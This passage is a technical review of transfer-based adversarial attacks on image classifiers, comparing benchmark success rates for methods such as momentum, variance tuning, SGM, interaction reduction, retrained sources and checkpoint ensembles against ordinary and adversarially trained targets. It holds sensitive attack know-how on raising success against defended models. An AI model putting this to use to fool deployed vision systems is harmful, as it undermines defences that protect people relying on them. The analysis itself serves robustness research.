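The benchmark's success rate includes images that the target would have misclassified anyway. Adversarially trained networks often make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary ones do. If c is the target's error rate on clean images and s is the share of its correct answers that the attack turns into errors, then

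S = c + (1 − c) · s

provided the perturbation doesn't happen to correct any mistakes. Even a useless attack would then score c.

Wang and colleagues' tables have no row for clean images. The lowest untargeted rate on this target is 38.4%, from ADA, which trains a network to generate perturbations. ADA may fool the target on a few images and accidentally correct its errors on a few others, so 38.4% is only a rough indication of the rate on clean images. The following illustration uses it as c.

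| Attack | Printed success rate | Implied share of correct answers changed, if c = 38.4% |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 2.1% |
| MI | 40.6% | 3.6% |
| VMI | 41.9% | 5.7% |
| PGN | 49.0% | 17.2% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 36.5% |

On this reading, momentum and variance tuning together nearly triple a very small success rate. The printed figures make the relative improvement look negligible and the attacks look much stronger than they are. A small error in c would change the first three figures considerably, so their exact ratios are unreliable.

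The floor affects the three scales for additivity differently. In percentage points, it multiplies every gain by 1 − c but leaves the sign of the interaction unchanged. When survival rates are multiplied, the same factor appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Gains in log-odds, however, can change substantially. For example, switching from I-FGSM to VMI multiplies the odds of success by 1.10 with the printed rates, but by 2.8 with the illustrative corrected rates. Testing additivity in log-odds on a secured target therefore requires the clean error rate, or a set of images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

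Targeted attacks give a useful check because a target rarely gives a clean image the wrong label that the attacker chose, so the success rate without an attack is close to zero. In the benchmark's targeted tests, every attack except OPS scores at most 0.3% on the adversarially trained network. L2T reaches 80.5% on VGG-16 and 86.8% against HGD, but only 0.2% against adversarial training and 0% against smoothing. Targeted attacks are harder in general, so these figures can't replace the missing clean error rate, but they support the view that few attacks control the adversarially trained network's output.

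OPS is a strange exception, at 45.2%, more than twice its targeted rate on the undefended VGG-16 (19.7%). The benchmark includes no explanation for why targeted attacks should succeed more often on the secured network.

Randomised smoothing probably has a floor as well. The lowest untargeted rate against it is 26.2%, from I-FGSM, and momentum raises that by only 1.2 points. HGD has a much lower floor, since ADA scores 1.4% against it. I-FGSM may hardly affect smoothing, so its higher raw rate there (26.2%, compared with 5.9% against HGD) doesn't show that it works better against smoothing.

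### Stronger defences and a smaller budget

Djilani and colleagues avoided most of this problem by counting a success only when the attack changes the target's prediction. If the target already misclassifies a clean input and its prediction stays the same, that error doesn't count, so an attack that does nothing scores zero. The measure still has a flaw, because it also counts a perturbation that changes a wrong label to the right one as a success.

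They also cut the budget to 4/255, the standard of RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and included several of its leading models as targets. They computed the transfer attacks on an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 and used 5,000 images. The table gives results for two targets: a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training, and Swin-L, a large transformer that combines adversarial training with extensive pretraining and data augmentation. The last row shows AutoAttack, a direct attack with full access to the target.

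| Attack | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 1.68% | 0.56% |
| VMI | 1.89% | 0.55% |
| DI | 2.20% | 0.85% |
| TI | 2.81% | 1.14% |
| SGM | 1.62% | 0.56% |
| AutoAttack | 43.84% | 25.98% |

Variance tuning adds 0.21 points to momentum on ResNet-50, which is within sampling error for 5,000 images, and nothing on Swin-L. AutoAttack shows that both targets have many adversarial examples within the budget, but the transfer attacks don't find them from this source.

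Every success rate here is near zero, so a ceiling can't explain the absence of a gain, and gains in percentage points are bound to look small. Even in relative terms, though, VMI improves on momentum by only about an eighth on ResNet-50, whereas on Wang and He's early secured networks it more than doubled momentum's average success rate for each of the four single source models.

Djilani and colleagues also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one while varying the number of steps. Their table of these results omits the perturbation budget, but the success rates are far too high for 4/255 and fit their runs at 16/255.

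| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| MI, five times the steps | 93.8% | 12.7% |
| TI | 83.5% | 15.6% |
| VMI | 94.8% | 12.7% |
| VMI, five times the steps | 99.1% | 14.8% |

TI again does worse than momentum against the ordinary network and better against the secured one. Because the two targets share an architecture, this is good evidence that the target's training causes the reversal.

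The comparison also controls for computation, which the earlier VMI experiments did not. On the secured target, momentum with five times the usual number of steps matches VMI with the usual number. At Wang and He's settings, VMI would use about four times as many gradients as the longer momentum attack. Variance tuning still adds 2.1 points when both attacks take five times the steps, so it does contribute something here. But an attacker limited to a fixed number of gradients might do just as well with momentum and more steps.

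Resistance to direct attacks doesn't fully predict resistance to transfer. The second-ranked defence in the test mixes the predictions of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. It did worse against momentum, DI, VMI and SGM than older networks with only standard adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network in the mixture makes it vulnerable to perturbations crafted on other ordinary networks. Larger versions of the best defences resisted AutoAttack better than smaller ones but were no harder to fool by transfer.

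Replacing ordinary source models with adversarially trained ones gave the largest improvement, raising success on the secured targets by about 6.4 points on average. The success rate of Ghost Networks, an attack that randomly alters the source's skip connections, rose from 0.53% to 8.16% on Swin-L. None of the techniques in the table above improves on momentum by nearly as much. The same switch lowered success on an ordinary ResNet-50 by an average of 35.2 points, so the attacker has to know or guess whether the target is secured.

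Djilani and colleagues measured gradient directions on 1,000 images and found that the gradients of secured targets align better with those of secured sources than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures differ. This fits the alignment account of transfer. If an ordinary source's gradient shares very little with a secured target's, removing noise from it can't help much, however many techniques the attacker combines. Those techniques can help more when the source is better aligned with the target.

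The stack would also need retesting on the new source. *The Scissors Effect* found that DI can reduce transfer from sources that resist adversarial examples, so a combination chosen on an ordinary source may include a component that reduces transfer from a secured one. Djilani and colleagues ran their attacks separately and did not test the larger stack of variance tuning, transformations and several sources. The most informative missing experiment would therefore test that stack on secured sources against leading defences at 4/255, removing one component at a time.

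## Comparisons across source architectures

Against the leading defences, Djilani and colleagues gained more by switching to an adversarially trained source than by adding variance tuning or DI to an ordinary one. Among ordinary sources, the plain attack can start with a high success rate and gain little from an added technique, or start low and gain a lot. Neither the starting rate nor that gain measures how much a stack of techniques adds beyond its best component.

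The 2020 tables from Wang, Ren and colleagues allow a comparison of all three quantities. The table below uses Inception-ResNet v2 as the target because it was the hardest model to fool from every source and so leaves the most room for improvement. Success rates are in per cent and gains are in percentage points.

| Source | Plain attack | Gain from IR | Best component | HybridIR | Gain over best component |
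|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.9 | 12.2 | | | |
| VGG-16 | 31.7 | 17.1 | | | |
| ResNet-34 | 23.9 | 25.2 | SGM (53.6) | 69.8 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 22.3 | 25.7 | VR (60.4) | 75.7 | 15.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 29.1 | 27.1 | VR (71.1) | 86.9 | 15.8 |
| DenseNet-201 | 37.6 | 19.0 | VR (71.8) | 86.5 | 14.7 |

A high starting rate does not predict a large gain from the interaction loss (IR). VGG-16 starts higher than three of the four networks listed below it, but IR adds less to it than to any of them. Averaged over the four targets that never served as sources, VGG-16 has the highest starting rate of all six sources, 44.3%, but IR adds 16.2 points to it, compared with 20.5 to 27.8 points for the ResNets and DenseNets.

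HybridIR's lead over its best component differs by at most 1.5 percentage points across the four sources, which is less than the standard error of about 2 points that each lead would have with 1,000 images. However, HybridIR removes a larger share of the failures that the best component leaves when the source is a DenseNet (55% and 52%) than when it is a ResNet (35% and 39%). The other three targets show the same pattern. The best component is stronger with the DenseNets and leaves fewer failures, so the same gain in points is a larger share of them.

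HybridIR's four components overlap on every source architecture. The combined attack leaves 1.5 to 2 times as many images correctly classified as it would if the components succeeded independently.

The best component changes from SGM to VR mainly because VR's gain varies more across source models. SGM adds between 29.7 and 34.8 points on all four sources, while VR adds 25.0 on ResNet-34, 38.1 on ResNet-152 and 42.0 on DenseNet-121. An attacker who chose SGM based on results from ResNet-34 would therefore be using the weaker technique on DenseNet-121.

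AlexNet and VGG-16 have no HybridIR results, because SGM needs skip connections and neither network has any. The steady gain of about 15 points therefore comes from only two related architecture families. Wu and colleagues did find cumulative gains outside those families when they combined momentum with VR on VGG-13.

### Skip connections

The first proposed cause of these differences is the skip connection. *Skip Connections Matter* supports this with an experiment that used gradients from selected routes through the last three residual blocks of ResNet-18 to attack VGG-19 on 5,000 images. The ordinary gradient fooled VGG-19 on 52.5% of images. Bypassing the residual branches of the last two blocks raised that to 62.1%, while the route through all three branches did worst. According to *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, bypassing every branch fails because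 it leaves the attack with too little information about the image, so SGM shrinks the branch gradients instead of deleting them.

*Skip Connections Matter* compares the plain attack with SGM on eight source models, with Inception v3 as the target. Each success rate is the average of five runs.

| Source | Plain attack | SGM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% | 5.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% | 19.1 |
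| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% | 13.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0% | 38.4% | 15.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% | 18.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% | 26.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.9% | 60.5% | 29.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% | 29.5 |

The paper concludes that, within a family of networks, more skip connections make adversarial examples more transferable. The pattern does not hold across families. SGM adds 5 points more on ResNet-34 than on ResNet-50, although both have 16 residual blocks, and it also adds more on ResNet-34 than on ResNet-101, which has 33. Within a family, networks with more skip connections are also deeper and have more parameters, so these results don't show which of the three matters. Training one design with and without its skip connections would be a better test.

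The gap between ResNets and DenseNets may be partly due to the settings. This experiment used a decay factor of 0.5 throughout, while the paper's main experiments used 0.5 for DenseNets and 0.2 for ResNets, so the table probably understates how much SGM can help on a ResNet. Wang, Ren and colleagues found the opposite order against the same target, with SGM adding 35.9 and 38.0 points on ResNet-34 and ResNet-152, and 29.1 and 27.6 on the two DenseNets. Their attacks also ran for 100 steps instead of ten, so the decay factor may not be the only reason for the difference.

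SGM can't help on VGG because it works by changing the balance between short and long routes from image to output, and VGG has only one route. In a single chain of L layers, multiplying every layer's derivative by γ multiplies the whole gradient by γ to the power L. Since this factor is positive, the sign of every gradient component stays the same, and the attack takes exactly the same step.

Networks without skip connections can also have paths of different lengths. An Inception v3 block sends its input through four parallel paths, some with one convolutional layer and others with two or three. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* extends SGM to such networks by shrinking the gradient more on longer paths. If a one-layer path contributes 1 to a pixel's gradient and a three-layer path contributes −1.5, the ordinary sum is −0.5. With a factor of 0.5 per layer,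 the sum becomes 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.31, so the attack moves the pixel in the opposite direction.

An attacker with a VGG source could replace SGM in a stack with LinBP, which needs no skip connections. But the resulting stack would differ from HybridIR, so it may not give the same 15-point gain.

### Depth, gradient direction and the penalty weight

Depth alone doesn't explain the differences in the first table. Moving from ResNet-34 to ResNet-152 lowers the plain attack's rate by 1.6 points, while moving from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 raises it by 8.5. VR's gain is 13.1 points larger on the deeper ResNet but 7.8 points smaller on the deeper DenseNet. A noisier gradient in ResNet-152 than in ResNet-34 could explain the larger gain, since VR's averaging would have more noise to remove, but by the same reasoning DenseNet-201 would need a less noisy gradient than DenseNet-121.

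Gradient alignment with the target could explain the starting rates, but the 2020 tables don't include the angles between gradients needed to check this. They do include the average interaction inside the plain attack's perturbations, which matches the starting rates poorly. Under the interaction account, lower values should mean better transfer, but ResNet-34 has by far the lowest value of the four sources and the second-lowest starting rate.

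Part of the trouble with comparing interactions across sources may be that they are measured in raw class scores. A network that produces scores twice as large will show interactions twice as large without behaving any differently. Comparing two attacks on the same source avoids this problem.

IR's gains are harder to compare across sources because the penalty weight λ also varied. Wang, Ren and colleagues doubled it for every source that wasn't a ResNet, reasoning that networks of different depths process signals with different efficiency. Since a larger λ raised success, the heavier penalty could account for all of DenseNet-121's slightly larger gain from IR. It could also account for DenseNet-121's better results on secured targets, where IR and TI combined more favourably than they did with ResNet-34 as the source. AlexNet and VGG-16 also had the heavier penalty but gained least, which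 the difference in λ can't easily explain.

### Transformers as sources

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a token, a list of numbers. An extra class token collects the information that the network uses for its prediction. Each block applies self-attention, which lets every token take in information from the others, and then an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately.

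*On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that ordinary attacks transfer poorly from vision transformers, even large ones. It attributes this to the usual loss, which is computed only from the last block's class token and makes no direct use of the class tokens that earlier blocks can produce. The paper proposes combining each block's class token with information from the patch tokens, then attacking all the blocks together as an ensemble of classifiers within one network.

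*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023) introduced TGR, which modifies gradients during the backward pass. It scales the gradient of each token in each block and removes the most extreme ones, so that a few tokens can't dominate the attack. The paper notes that TGR, though designed for transformers, can be extended to convolutional source models.

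SGM carries over from ResNets to vision transformers because both the attention step and the MLP have skip connections around them. It multiplies the gradient by γ (below 1) when the gradient passes through either the attention step or the MLP, and by γ² when it passes through both.

The February 2026 benchmark from Wang and colleagues includes ten attacks computed on a transformer, usually the standard ViT. The next table compares some of them with attacks computed on ResNet-50. The averages cover only targets that neither set of attacks used as a source: the convolutional networks VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3, and the transformers PiT, Visformer and Swin.

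| Source | Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MI | 49.6% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-50 | SGM | 64.9% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50 | BPA (restores gradients that activation functions block) | 92.1% | 63.5% |
| ViT | TGR | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| ViT | ATT (rescales gradients layer by layer and drops patches) | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| ViT | FPR (varies the attention maps) | 78.6% | 64.2% |
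| ViT | LL2S (exploits redundancy in attention and tokens) | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| ViT | ATA (targets attention and sensitive tokens) | 60.0% | 12.5% |

The attacks generated on ResNet-50 do 24 to 29 points worse on transformers than on convolutional networks. TGR, ATT and LL2S, which are generated on transformers, do about equally well on both. However, an attack generated on one transformer can still fail on another. ATA, also generated on a transformer, fools VGG-16 on 87.0% of images but Swin, another transformer, on only 8.4%, which may be little more than Swin's error rate on clean images.

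The benchmark has no row for momentum alone on ViT, so its results can't separate what TGR or LL2S adds from what the source contributes, and they give no evidence about stacking. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* describes attacks designed for transformers as orthogonal to SGM, but the benchmark doesn't include the pairs that would test this. The best available evidence is from TA-Bench, where SGM added more to a stack than to the plain attack when the source was Swin, but less when it was ResNet-50. SGM may help much on transformers only when combined with other techniques, but one transformer is too few to generalize from.

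### Retrained sources

An attacker can retrain the source model instead of improving the attack. Wang and colleagues test several ways of doing this. The averages below cover the seven undefended targets used throughout the benchmark.

| Method | Change to the source | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MI | None | 34.3% |
| MTA | Trains a source whose adversarial examples fool other available models | 51.0% |
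| DSM | Trains a new source to imitate a teacher network's outputs | 63.7% |
| MA | Fine-tunes the source to agree with a second, independently trained network | 72.6% |
| AWT | Adjusts the source's weights, using adversarial examples, to make the loss flatter | 80.9% |
| DRA | Fine-tunes the source to align its gradient with the distribution of the data | 88.2% |

DRA also has the highest reported average in its category, 86.4%, which includes results on ResNet-50 and the five defences. Its fine-tuning pushes the source's gradient towards the direction in which an image becomes more or less typical of its class. Following that gradient should make an image look less like its class to any model that has learned the same data, not just to the source. DRA applies the alignment account to training, and its result is probably the strongest support for that account. The result isn't conclusive,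 because fine-tuning may also smooth the source's loss.

The benefit of retraining varies, with results ranging from 51.0% to 88.2%. OPS outperforms DRA on the same seven targets, reaching 96.5% from an unmodified ResNet-50, but DRA does better against adversarial training (70.8% versus 60.9%) and randomised smoothing (85.7% versus 69.4%).

DRA also needs its extra computation only once, to fine-tune the source model, and can then run an ordinary momentum attack with ten gradients per image. OPS needs extra computation for every image, so DRA could require much less in total for someone attacking thousands of images.

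### Several checkpoints of one model

An attacker who trains their own source model can save copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025), Li, He and colleagues (not the group that designed TA-Bench) averaged the gradients of many checkpoints. They reasoned that a network first learns patterns that any good classifier needs, and later picks up details specific to its own training images and design.

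They measure that later stage by the gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on new ones. For checkpoint t, with gap G_t, the weight is

p_t = exp(−k · G_t) / Σ exp(−k · G_s)

where the sum runs over all checkpoints and k = 1. The method discards checkpoints whose accuracy is below 60% of the final model's, then takes the highest-weighted ones until their weights add up to 98%. The attack averages the gradients of the selected checkpoints equally.

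With a ResNet-18 source, adding checkpoints with small gaps raised attack success, but adding the late, overfitted ones lowered it, so success depended on which checkpoints were used as well as how many. On four convolutional targets, the selected checkpoints averaged 89.1% success, compared with 80.8% for checkpoints chosen uniformly at random.

The main comparison is with an ordinary ensemble of four networks: ResNet-18, Inception v3 and two small transformers, ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny. It also includes LGV, which makes variants of one network by training it further at a high learning rate. All the attacks use I-FGSM.

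| Method | Source | Four convolutional targets | Four transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Four networks | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| LGV | ResNet-18 | 85.2% | 29.1% |
| LGV | ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny | 71.8% | 28.8% |
| Checkpoints | ResNet-18 | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| Checkpoints | ViT-Tiny | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Checkpoints | ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny | 91.1% | 61.8% |

Combining the two sets of checkpoints gives a cumulative gain, beating the better single source by 2.0 points on convolutional targets and 15.9 on transformers. But combining two sources does not reliably help. With LGV, it lowers the result by 13.4 points on convolutional targets and gives no gain on transformers.

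The ResNet-18 attack's lead over the ordinary ensemble partly reflects the number of models. The ensemble has four, while the ResNet-18 attack averages gradients from about 40 checkpoints at each of ten steps, or about 400 gradients per image. When Li, He and colleagues drew only four checkpoints at each step, the attack's rate fell to 82.1% on convolutional targets, still far ahead of the ensemble, and to 26.8% on transformers, well behind the ensemble, which benefits there from including two transformers. On CIFAR-10's small images, enlarging the ordinary ensemble to 40 models raised its rate from 91.7% to 98.2%, close to the checkpoints' 99.9%.

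The checkpoint attack doesn't need a large source model. It was weaker with very small networks such as ResNet-8, but it worked almost as well with ResNet-14 as with bigger networks.

### Do source changes replace the stacked gains?

If a better source removed the same weakness as the added techniques, those techniques would add little when used with that source. Wang, Ren and colleagues' results allow a 2×2 test of this, comparing attacks with and without IR from two sources, DenseNet-121 alone and an ensemble of ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121 is the best single source of the three, and the target is again Inception-ResNet v2.

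| | DenseNet-121 | Three-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attack | 29.1% | 59.1% |
| With IR | 56.2% | 78.4% |

The two changes together beat the better one alone by 19.3 points. Their combined gain is 7.8 points less than the sum of their separate gains, but the combined success rate is 3.7 points higher than expected if the two succeeded independently. The best result still came from stacking techniques on a single source, with HybridIR reaching 86.9% from DenseNet-121. The published results don't include HybridIR on the ensemble.

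The checkpoint study found a similar pattern. Adding momentum to the ResNet-18 checkpoints raised success from 89.1% to 95.2% on convolutional targets and from 33.3% to 53.2% on transformers. Adding DI as well raised the rates to 97.4% and 61.0%. On transformers, momentum added 19.9 points, nearly double the 10.5 it adds from a single ResNet-50 in the 2026 benchmark. DI added a further 7.8 points, less than half of the 17.7 it adds in that benchmark. DI and the checkpoints may have overlapping effects, since both average out reliance on one particular view of the image, but the two experiments' sources and targets differ too much to be sure.

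Techniques added later still tend to raise the success rate by fewer percentage points when the source model is better. Variance tuning added fewer points in Wang and He's four-source stack, mostly because the success rate was already close to 100%.

A combination that helps with one source ensemble can also hurt with another. CWA, which combines a flatness search with a similarity reward, clearly beat momentum in the Similar Target experiments, where most of the sources were ResNets. In the 2026 benchmark, the sources are ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3, and the transformers are the only undefended targets outside the ensemble. There CWA averages 39.7%, against 54.4% for simply averaging the models. The settings and targets changed along with the sources, so the benchmark doesn't show which change removed CWA's advantage.

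The benchmark tests DRA's retrained source with only one attack and never adds VR, DI or SGM, so whether adding them would help remains open. DRA's success rate on the seven unsecured targets is 88.2%, so adding other techniques could raise it by at most 11.8 points. More than half of the remaining failures are on two transformers, ViT and PiT, where DRA succeeds on 75.3% and 77.7% of images.
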